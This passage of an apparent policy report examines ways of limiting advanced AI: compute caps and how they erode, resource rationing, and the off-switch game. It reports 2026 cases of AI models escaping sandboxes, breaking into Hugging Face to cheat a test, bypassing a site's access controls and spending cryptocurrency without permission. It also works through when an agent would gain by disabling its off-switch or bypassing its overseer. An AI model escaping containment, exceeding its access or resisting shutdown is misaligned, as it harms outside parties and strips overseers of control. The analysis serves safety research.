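Aguirre counts more computation than is usual. Besides the model's own training run, he includes every computation that could have affected the result, including fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model), data preparation and the training of any other AI that supplied data. He traces these computations back through earlier models to the point where a person significantly changed the input.

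When he wrote in March 2025, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any developer had used. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, released later that year, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the cap. But the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and companies seldom publish their totals. A run in 2026 may well have passed 10²⁷ without appearing in a public database.

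Many of the year's best models used far less compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often much less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. On the usual count, every model under 10²⁶ FLOP used less than a tenth of the compute that Aguirre's training cap would allow.

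To enforce the caps, Aguirre would first have the US government ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to halt any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The government would press other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any closely linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", much like the keep-alive licences described above.

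The next step would be a treaty between the United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips. It would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chips would report their use directly to that agency. Members would restrict exports of powerful hardware to countries that did not join. The company reports would begin as quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually become cryptographically signed totals attached to each output.

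The plan's best feature is that only a handful of large companies would have to do anything. Aguirre says plainly that it also depends on the US and Chinese governments each deciding, for its own reasons, that it doesn't want superintelligence.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose that methods become g times more efficient each year, so that a developer needs only 1/g as much compute to reach the same loss. After t years, a cap of C allows what would have taken

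C × gᵗ

at the start. If g is 3, the cap is worth 3⁵ = 243 times as much after five years, and 10²⁷ FLOP does the work of 2.4 × 10²⁹.

By the same calculation, a model that needed the full 10²⁷ FLOP at the start needs only 4 × 10²⁴ five years later. That is below Aguirre's reporting threshold, so a company could train it without telling anyone. To prevent this, the agency would have to cut both thresholds to a third of their value every year, and each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before.

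Estimates of g vary. In a 2024 paper for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of language models and concluded that efficiency had doubled every eight months, or grown 2.83-fold a year, for a total of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. (Spread evenly over eleven years, that total is closer to 2.5-fold a year.) Comparing their own figure with Ho's, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the same period, or 2.1-fold a year, and far less for small training runs.

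| Yearly gain, g | Basis | Value of the cap after 5 years | Years until a 10²⁷ model needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 8 times | 11 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 41 times | 6.2 |
| 2.83 | Ho and colleagues | 182 times | 4.4 |
| 3 | Round figure | 243 times | 4.2 |

Aguirre acknowledges this problem. He cites a study in which the compute needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and writes that at such a rate a limit for the most capable systems "would not be a useful one for very long". The agency he proposes could therefore lower the caps. But a cap that must fall every year is much harder to negotiate than a single number, especially when experts' estimates of the right cut range from a third to two thirds.

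Cheaper hardware causes a different problem by letting more people afford 10²⁷ FLOP, though it doesn't change what that much computing can do. Aguirre estimated that a cluster of the newest chips at his lower speed threshold cost about $5 million in early 2025. If the price of computing keeps falling by 30% a year, the historical rate he cites, the same speed will cost about $840,000 after five years, and the agency will have many more owners to watch. The number of large models is rising as well. Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

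### Do the gains need scale?

The table is based on the assumption that better methods help equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by taking a small modern model and removing its improvements one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements the researchers couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain was about 76-fold, which is smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 290.

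They found most of the missing gain by changing the scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers (the design behind today's language models) at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in big runs, added a factor of 3.7.

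This strengthens the case for a cap. Part of the measured progress required no new ideas, because the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got bigger. If runs stop growing, that part stops too. Gundlach's team illustrates this with mixture-of-experts, a later improvement that uses only some of the network for each token. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is twice as efficient as them at every size.

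A cap might also lead researchers to drop methods that help only in very large runs, since these methods can look useless in the smaller runs the cap allows. Gundlach's team concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow the improvement of algorithms.

It's a long extrapolation, though. The models in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the results depend on how well the team tuned an old design that few people still study. Their total also falls short of Ho's by a factor of 6.5. (Another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that Ho's estimate is about ten times too high, which would close the gap.)

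*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but questions what it means for the future. The usual model says that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An extreme version of scale-dependence would be

capability = min(A, T) × T,

so that once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Under a cap on T, progress would eventually stop. But the paper suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because large runs were what they were planning. Under a cap, they would have every reason to look for methods that work within it.

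The evidence also ends in 2023. A member of Gundlach's team told a critic, in the forum exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that reinforcement learning and several newer techniques are important but fall outside the period the team studied.

McCandlish's disclosure covers the later period and is evidence against relying on scale-dependence to keep a cap effective. Models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, although Grok 4 had used more than five times that much the year before. The forum writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since some of those plans assume that inspectors can watch every cluster big enough to matter. Another participant replied that the disclosure refers only to "most" Claude models, so the very strongest may have used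 more. That's a fair point, but a company could do harm without having the strongest model in the world.

A final training run that uses little compute may also have taken a lot of compute to prepare. Transformer reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to test training recipes before they commit to a long run. Aguirre's rules don't count trial models that people look at and discard. His cap would therefore leave unrestricted much of the research that makes it less effective, unless the agency also limited experiments.

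### Capping the result instead

Setting the limit on loss instead of compute could account for better algorithms. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A more efficient training method would bring a developer to a loss limit sooner, whereas under a compute cap it lets the developer train a more capable model.

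Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve, which includes three models the company had not released. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because a company could stop at the agreed loss and put all its remaining effort into that second stage. Loss also depends on the test text, so rivals would have to agree on a common one. Nobody can read loss off a chip or an electricity meter. A loss limit is probably best used alongside a compute cap, at least until companies are willing to let outsiders run the test.

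### Longer thinking, distillation and scattered chips

A model can also improve after training by using more compute on each answer. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes much more compute to produce. If that's right, a model trained at the 10²⁷ cap could perform like an older kind of model trained with 10²⁸.

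Aguirre's speed cap is meant for this, but it is loose. Suppose a model uses a trillion of its weights for each token and does about two operations per weight. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, it could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Real hardware would support fewer. But if a model within the training cap can be a genius, the speed cap still allows roughly the "server farm full of a million digital geniuses" that Aguirre says nobody needs.

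The speed cap would also become less restrictive over time. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and price competition, which don't affect a limit measured in FLOP. But even the low figure is three times the yearly gain in the worked example, so the speed cap could need lowering more often than the training cap.

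Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the student benefits from the teacher's training without having to repeat it. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that this made their development much faster and cheaper.

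China's commerce ministry rejected the charges as groundless on 9 September. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The two governments disagree about whether the practice is theft, but neither denies that models learn from one another this way, so a compute cap has to account for distillation whichever government is right.

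Aguirre would add the teacher's training compute to the student's. Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on answers from two large models that took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. The small model counts as 1.22 × 10²⁷ FLOP and is illegal, though both of its teachers are legal and probably more capable. The rule is strict enough as written but hard to enforce, because the student's developer may not know how much compute the teachers used, and a company that secretly distils a rival's model won't report it.

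If every teacher model is under the cap, distillation alone probably won't produce a student model far more capable than its teachers. Distillation has more effect on how quickly capabilities spread. A capability that only three companies could afford in January may be affordable for thirty by December, including some too small for anyone to monitor.

The last way around a cap is to split up the hardware. Training a large model currently needs very fast connections between chips, which is why Aguirre's stricter checks apply to closely linked clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Twenty separate sites, each with nine tenths of that capacity, could together do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 64 days if they ran at full speed and lost no time exchanging data, though with today's methods they would lose a lot. But Epoch AI expects that developers who can't make their training runs any longer may spread them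 over more clusters, so companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem with or without a cap.

Spreading out an oversized run wouldn't make it legal, since the cap applies to the total. It would only avoid the automatic check, so inspectors would have to find the run through chip sales, power use and informers. That is easier for a run costing a billion dollars than for one costing five million.

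### What a delay is worth

Aguirre replies that a cap doesn't have to last forever. He expects it to become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but thinks it would give people "valuable time and crucial control" in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how much a cap would slow progress. Without a cap, training compute grows about 5-fold a year and methods improve perhaps 3-fold, for a combined gain of 15-fold. Once developers reach the cap, only the 3-fold gain from methods remains. Since ln 15 / ln 3 is about 2.5, a year's worth of uncapped progress would then take about two and a half years. If methods improve 2.1-fold a year, which is Gundlach's figure, it would take a little over three. The delay would be longer if methods improve more slowly without bigger runs to test them on, and shorter if the leaks are large.

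*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with modest budgets and finds that they still catch up eventually, as long as some improvements in method become common knowledge, though secrecy at the top companies could slow them considerably. A cap therefore delays when many people can build a given system. That delay may be worth more than slowing the leaders, because it gives banks, hospitals and software companies longer to prepare.

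Aguirre accepts that a cap would delay cures for diseases and calls this a real drawback, though he thinks today's models have many uses that people have barely begun to explore. Lifting the cap could also cause a sudden jump in capability. If the formula with min(A, T) is even roughly right, years of unused algorithmic improvements would take effect at once when developers were allowed bigger runs. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce that risk.

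A few measurements would help show whether the delay from a cap was worthwhile. After the cap took effect, scores on broad tests of ability should rise more slowly than before, and the time small developers take to match the leaders should not shrink. If scores kept rising at the old rate, the cap would be having little effect. It is harder to show that people used the delay. Pachocki's scheme has an advantage here because it ties each new limit to a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. If monitoring were no better at the end of a four-year pause, the pause would have done little more than postpone the danger.

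## Can a running system be kept within a fixed budget of memory, time and access?

A company that runs a single agent can limit much more than compute, and it can set new limits for each job. The billing company might give its coding agent eight hours on four of the rented chips, 20 million tokens, $50 for paid services, and access to two network addresses, one for the billing program and one for its documentation.

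A resource limit is reliable only if something other than the agent enforces it. An agent may forget or misread an instruction to spend no more than $50, but a payment card with a $50 limit would still cap its spending.

| Resource | What enforces the ration | What the ration prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The operating system ends any program that has used up its time. | A job that runs unnoticed for weeks |
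| Working memory | The operating system limits ordinary memory. The software that runs the model limits its context window, the text it can take into account at once. | Plans and calculations much larger than the job needs |
| Stored memory | File permissions limit what the agent can save, and a reset deletes it after the job. | Knowledge or plans that build up over many jobs |
| Tokens | The server that runs the model counts them and stops at the limit. | More reasoning and action than anyone has time to check |
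| Money | The bank or cloud company declines further payments. | Renting machines, buying data or hiring people |
| Network access | A firewall blocks every address that isn't on a list. | Break-ins elsewhere, and leaks of weights or customer data |
| Copies | The scheduler, which starts jobs on the machines, refuses new ones. | Thousands of helpers working faster than people can follow |

These limits depend on one another. An agent with money and network access can rent processors that the company's own operating system doesn't control. If each agent may use a million tokens and the first one may start 1,000 helpers, together they can use about a billion, so the server has to count the helpers' tokens against the limit of the agent that started them. OpenAI has already put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, according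 to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Time, tokens and money are easy to count. Network access is harder to limit because a little of it can do as much harm as a lot. A stolen password is only a few bytes long, so halving an agent's data allowance doesn't halve the risk. The company running the agent has to decide which connections to allow, and one bad choice may be enough to let the agent escape.

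### Artificial stupidity

A system's budget can be set by copying the limits of the human brain. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed this as a way to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) at or below the level of an average person. AGI means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The term "artificial stupidity" already described chatbots that make typing mistakes to seem human, and video-game enemies that miss their first shot to give the player a chance.

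They estimated that the brain stores between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ bits, counting one bit for each connection between neurons. They recommended far less for a machine, because it might store information much more compactly. Their example was 10⁷ bits, a little over a megabyte, a figure from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. They considered anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, since that much storage could hold roughly the whole text of English Wikipedia.

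People can keep about seven items in mind at once. The machine's short-term memory would therefore hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, and it would fetch those items more slowly than a person recalls things. An artificial delay would slow down its vision, because people need about a tenth of a second to process a complex image. Its decisions would follow Hick's law, a finding from psychology about how long people take to choose:

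T = a + b · H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here T is the time taken, a and b are constants, and pᵢ is the probability of option i. H measures uncertainty in bits. H is 3 for eight equally likely options and 6 for 64, so each doubling of the number of options adds the same delay.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also wanted to stop the system from rewriting its code, buying computing power online or erasing its logs. They suggested building in human biases too. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take, would supposedly prevent the system from planning a successful takeover. (People have the planning fallacy, and some of them have carried out successful coups.)

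The main problem is the assumption that human-sized resources give human-sized abilities. The paper's upper estimate for the brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second. The trillion-weight model in the earlier speed-cap example needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so one brain's worth of computing would produce

10¹⁷ / (2 × 10¹²) = 50,000 tokens per second.

That is enough for 1,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks. Real hardware would manage fewer, but the total would still far exceed one person's output. Trazzi and Yampolskiy anticipated this. They noted that evolution may not have given the brain the most efficient algorithms, and concluded that limiting operations isn't enough.

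The 10-gigabyte storage limit is too strict to allow the strongest models but too loose to keep general knowledge out of weaker ones. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, a hundred times the limit. A model with 8 billion weights would fit, and models of that size can already answer questions about much of what is in Wikipedia.

Human limits don't make people harmless. The physicists who built the atomic bomb could each keep only about seven things in mind at once, but they worked in a large group and wrote things down. An agent with helpers and a folder of notes can do the same. Every day, ordinary fraudsters talk people into doing worse things than changing a program's code, and a program could try thousands of conversations at once. This counts against Trazzi and Yampolskiy's argument that a system of human intelligence couldn't manipulate people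 into changing its code because that would take superhuman powers of persuasion.

They conceded that a system under such heavy limits might not have general intelligence, and that the design could never produce a safe superintelligence.

### Rationing what a system knows

Operators could limit what a system knows instead of slowing it down. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this idea in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied risks from advanced technology. He assumed that AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, that nobody understood its inner workings, that people would use it widely anyway, and that no full solution to the safety problem was ready.

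MDL stands for minimum description length, which here means making a system as compact as possible. Drexler's basic operation is

Improve(base AI, object AI, measure) → new AI,

in which the base AI rewrites the object AI to score better on the chosen measure. The obvious measure is intelligence. Drexler would use small size instead, as long as the new AI could still learn a wide range of tasks from a teacher. (This differs from the distillation in the previous section, where one model learns from another's outputs.)

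The smallest system that can still learn should contain few facts, because facts take up space and a teacher can supply them later. Intelligence alone can't replace them, so even a very clever system can't guess Chinese or Klingon vocabulary without having seen any of the language. Detailed plans for acting in the outside world should disappear too, since they depend on facts about it. An opaque system might contain a plan hidden in a part it needs for learning, but Drexler expected the rewriting to replace such parts with simpler ones, even if nobody understood the originals.

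People would then teach this nearly empty learner one speciality and control all the information it received, an approach Drexler called knowledge metering. A system for designing hypersonic aircraft could learn about structures, heat and airflow, but not about politics or human language.

The system also gets information from its tasks. A thousand orders for aircraft parts, for instance, reveal a lot about the customers. To keep the system from accumulating this information, the operators save a copy of it after teaching and return to that copy after every task, so each task starts with the same knowledge. Under a looser rule, some results could carry over in a standard form, such as a mathematical theorem or a circuit design. The operators could also shrink the system a second time after teaching, to remove its ability to learn more.

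Resets are easy with today's language models. The weights normally stay the same while a model works, so each new session can start with an empty context window. Anything the agent has saved can still carry over. If the billing company lets its agent keep one kilobyte of notes a day, a year's notes come to 365 kilobytes, about the length of a novel, and an employee could read them all. If notes are unlimited, a reset achieves much less, because the agent can save everything and read it back in the next session.

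Knowledge metering suits these models much less well. Much of their usefulness comes from being trained on a large share of human writing. A coding agent that knew nothing about people or businesses would struggle with a customer's complaint that her invoice had the wrong VAT rate.

### Too limited to be useful

Bostrom's trade-off, that a system limited enough to be safe may be too limited to be useful, applies to every limit on memory, time or access. A clever system may also infer a great deal from the little it receives. Drexler wrote that once a system has seen samples of everyday knowledge, the extent of what it can infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". The billing program alone would show which countries the company sells to, what it charges and when it closes for holidays, and any comments the programmers left in the code might reveal disagreements among the staff.

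Drexler proposed making narrow AI systems more useful by combining them. One system would translate between the human users and a group of specialist systems, each with a fixed format for questions and answers. He warned that safe components could add up to a risky whole, and he left open how to judge when that had happened. Combining a language specialist with an engineering specialist, for example, could give the group knowledge of both people and machines.

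After a serious security incident in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If both have to run on a fixed supply of chips, a company gets about 83% (100/120) of the work it would get without monitoring. OpenAI said isolation also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of jobs were still waiting for stronger protection in mid-August.

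Doing 17 per cent less work is a serious disadvantage in a race between companies, but it doesn't turn a capable system into an ordinary dumb program. Monitoring and isolation avoid the worst of Bostrom's trade-off because they don't reduce the model's intelligence. This also means they have to work against a system that keeps all of its abilities.

### How the rations held in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the models did this to cheat on a test. The test was an internal cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*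 (2026), the company said the models became "hyperfocused" and went to "extreme lengths" to get the solution.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) attributed the break-in to two of OpenAI's most advanced models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's later investigation found that most of the activity came from a research model it had no plans to release.

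More than one limit on the agents failed. They reached outside systems, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate passed messages to one another. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, the day after an internal service became unstable and stopped. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools.

The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would break out of its environment, because these models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and so had both the skills and a reason to look for weaknesses. But it weakens the idea that limits work regardless of the system's characteristics. A cap on memory may work the same way whatever the system's goal, but a network barrier depends on the security of its software, and a system that is better at hacking is more likely to find a way through.

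OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

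In the next breach, on 20 September, an agent practising a search task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Detection had clearly improved since July. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it still took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. At 50 tokens a second, one agent could write 450,000 tokens in that time, several novels' worth. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers.

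Another OpenAI model in training bypassed the access controls of a government statistics site to obtain data. It also used, without permission, cryptocurrency meant for testing.

OpenAI ended live internet access during frontier training, and its models now use a stored version of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). This preserves much of the value of practising with web pages, though a stored page can't show today's news or accept an order. OpenAI said complete isolation wasn't feasible because some monitoring and testing still needed outside connections. Anthropic also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

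OpenAI set out the full system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A sandbox restricts what a model may do, a virtual machine separates its job from the underlying computer, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, without waiting for human review.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack this containment continually. In one round of tests, they used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get past the barriers and reach the internet. Kitson reports that some left their sandboxes and others communicated between machines that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects whose software it relied on. It said that its monitors caught every attempt, but that stronger models might find weaknesses nobody knows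 about yet.

These rules are strictest during training. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees start using it for real work outside the sandbox, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. At this stage usefulness mostly takes priority over restricting access, because a coding agent can't do its job without access to the code.

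### Does a one-hour job remove the reason to seek more?

Most goals give an agent a reason to acquire more resources, as Omohundro argued, but a deadline weakens that reason. Suppose the billing company tells its agent to improve the program for one hour, and the agent cares only about how good the program is when the hour ends. Getting another machine or continuing to run after that hour is then no use to it. The agent also has no reason to start a scheme that takes weeks to work, which rules out many of the most worrying schemes.

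A one-hour deadline limits how long the agent works, but not how much it uses in that time. With twice as many processors it can test more changes, and with ten helpers it can try ten ideas at once. ExploitGym shows the same weakness in a real system. The models had a narrow task with a definite solution, and they still went far outside their environment to get it.

The company could replace "improve" with something the agent can finish, such as making all 40 of the program's tests pass. This helps less than it seems to. Suppose that one machine has a 50% chance of finding the fix in time, and that each extra machine halves the chance of failure. With n machines,

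P(success) = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

Five machines give about a 97% chance of success, ten give 99.9%, and twenty give 99.9999%. Each additional machine raises that chance slightly, so an agent that maximizes it always has a reason to add another.

If the agent is told to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, five machines would be enough, but it could also use a thousand, because the rule doesn't favour smaller plans. Penalising the agent for each machine works better. If the penalty equals the loss of one percentage point of success, the agent will add a sixth machine, which raises the chance of success by 1.6 points, but not a seventh, which would raise it by only 0.8.

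A penalty for using resources has to cover everything the agent might use. If the company counts only its own machines, the agent incurs no penalty for using somebody else's computer. The penalty is also part of the goal the agent is trained on, so it works only if the agent has learned that goal, which developers can't yet check reliably. A scheduler that enforces a limit of six machines by refusing to start a seventh doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

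An agent whose goal has no natural end point regains the reasons to acquire resources that the deadline removed. Suppose setting up an extra server takes three hours and then saves ten minutes a day. The server is useless for a one-hour job, but an agent whose job is to keep the billing program as fast as possible recovers the three hours after 18 days and saves time from then on. The agent has the same reason to get spare money, wider access and anything else that might be useful later, and the further ahead it looks, the more of them are worth getting.

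A company could create such a goal by accident. It might give the agent one hour every day, let it keep notes, and train it on the program's speed at the end of the year. The agent could then use part of Monday's hour to prepare for Tuesday. Drexler's resets help by removing most of the ways to carry an advantage forward. His specialist systems would use the resources people had assigned to them, deliver an answer and start again from the saved copy.

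Even a one-hour agent would usually do better with ninety minutes. The clock therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

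## Why might an AI system resist being switched off?

An agent that would do better with ninety minutes than with sixty would also do better if nobody could switch it off after forty. Suppose the billing company's agent will get all the program's tests to pass if it runs for the full hour, and its goal gives that result a value of 100. If someone switches it off early, half the tests will still fail, and the result will be worth 50. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance of this. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

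0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

If it disables the switch, it can expect 100, minus the value of any work it gives up to do so. An agent that only maximizes expected value will therefore disable the switch whenever that costs less than 10. In general, it will interfere when

q × (V_on − V_off) > c,

where q is the chance of a shutdown that it can prevent, V_on and V_off are the values of staying on and going off, and c is the cost of interfering.

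Like Omohundro's chess robot, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. The AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Conitzer also cites an experiment with game-playing agents that learned by seeking out new experiences. Dying only sent them back to the beginning of the game, but they avoided it because the beginning had become too familiar.

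The agent also has to know about the switch and be able to interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero presumably doesn't know that people could shut it down, and couldn't stop them anyway, so its preferences make no difference. V_on must also be larger than V_off, because if it were smaller, the agent would have a reason to press the switch itself.

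A person who decides to switch off an agent usually thinks something is going wrong, so her decision is useful information for an agent that cares about what she wants. The calculation leaves this out because it treats a shutdown like a power cut, which is unrelated to the quality of the agent's work.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a simple model with one agent and one human. The agent's aim is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth u to her. She knows u, while the agent has only a probability for each possible value. The agent moves first and has three choices:

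- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell the human its plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which yields u, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human lets the plan go ahead when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting yields max(u, 0), the larger of u and 0. That is never less than u and never less than 0, so the same holds on average:

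E[max(u, 0)] ≥ E[u] and E[max(u, 0)] ≥ 0.

Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative, whatever the agent believes. It is strictly better if the agent thinks u could be either positive or negative.

Imagine that the billing agent has rewritten the way the program rounds tax. It believes there is a 90% chance that the company will benefit, with u = +10, and a 10% chance that the change breaks an agreement with a customer, with u = −20. Its choices are worth

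acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

switching itself off: 0

waiting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The agent is fairly confident in its change, but it still gains 2 by leaving the human in control of the switch, because she will stop the change in the one case in ten where it does harm. A random power cut gives no such benefit, because it stops good and bad changes alike. If power cuts stopped a tenth of all changes, the agent's expected gain would fall from 7 to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and it would have a reason to protect its power supply.

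This answer to Russell's coffee argument is attractive because nobody has to program the agent to respect the switch. The agent respects it because it aims to help but is unsure how. If the agent were certain that u was +10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance of a human mistake would make waiting worse than acting.

### When the human makes mistakes

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that an agent has less reason to wait when the human chooses badly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief about u and any rate of error. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the tax example is worth

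0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e.

The value of waiting falls below 7, the value of acting, once the error rate e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. A more confident agent tolerates less error. If it thinks the change is 99% likely to be good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it prefers to act even when the error rate is just 2%.

The two kinds of mistake have different effects. Suppose the human catches every bad change but also stops a quarter of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, less than the 7 from acting, so the agent would rather bypass her. If she approves everything, waiting is also worth 7, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch does no good. Conitzer thinks this second failure is a real possibility, because people may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits of a system they ought to shut down.

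People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human like this, with the agent's beliefs about u following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × k,

where r measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with u, and k is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty increases the advantage, while a strong expectation that the plan is good or bad tends to reduce it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a reworked version of the game. With an imperfectly rational human, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

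Developers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want can't identify plans worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful. Its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a coding agent that could make thousands of different edits.

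The model also leaves out any harm from waiting. In the tax example, waiting is worth only 2 more than acting, so if a delay until the next morning would lose the company 3, the agent does better by going ahead. People who want an agent to consult them should therefore answer quickly.

### Finding out some other way

In the basic game, the agent learns about u only from the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation. Suppose the billing agent could find out for certain whether the tax change was good by reading the company's contracts. Acting on what it read would be worth 9, compared with 8.45 for waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time. The agent could do better by disabling the switch, reading the contracts and deciding for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's willingness to defer depends on both how accurate its beliefs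 are and what else it can learn from.

The same paper discusses work by Milli and others showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions. So an agent that learns more about people could become more helpful and less obedient. This is good if its model of them is right, but people need an off-switch mainly because the model may be wrong.

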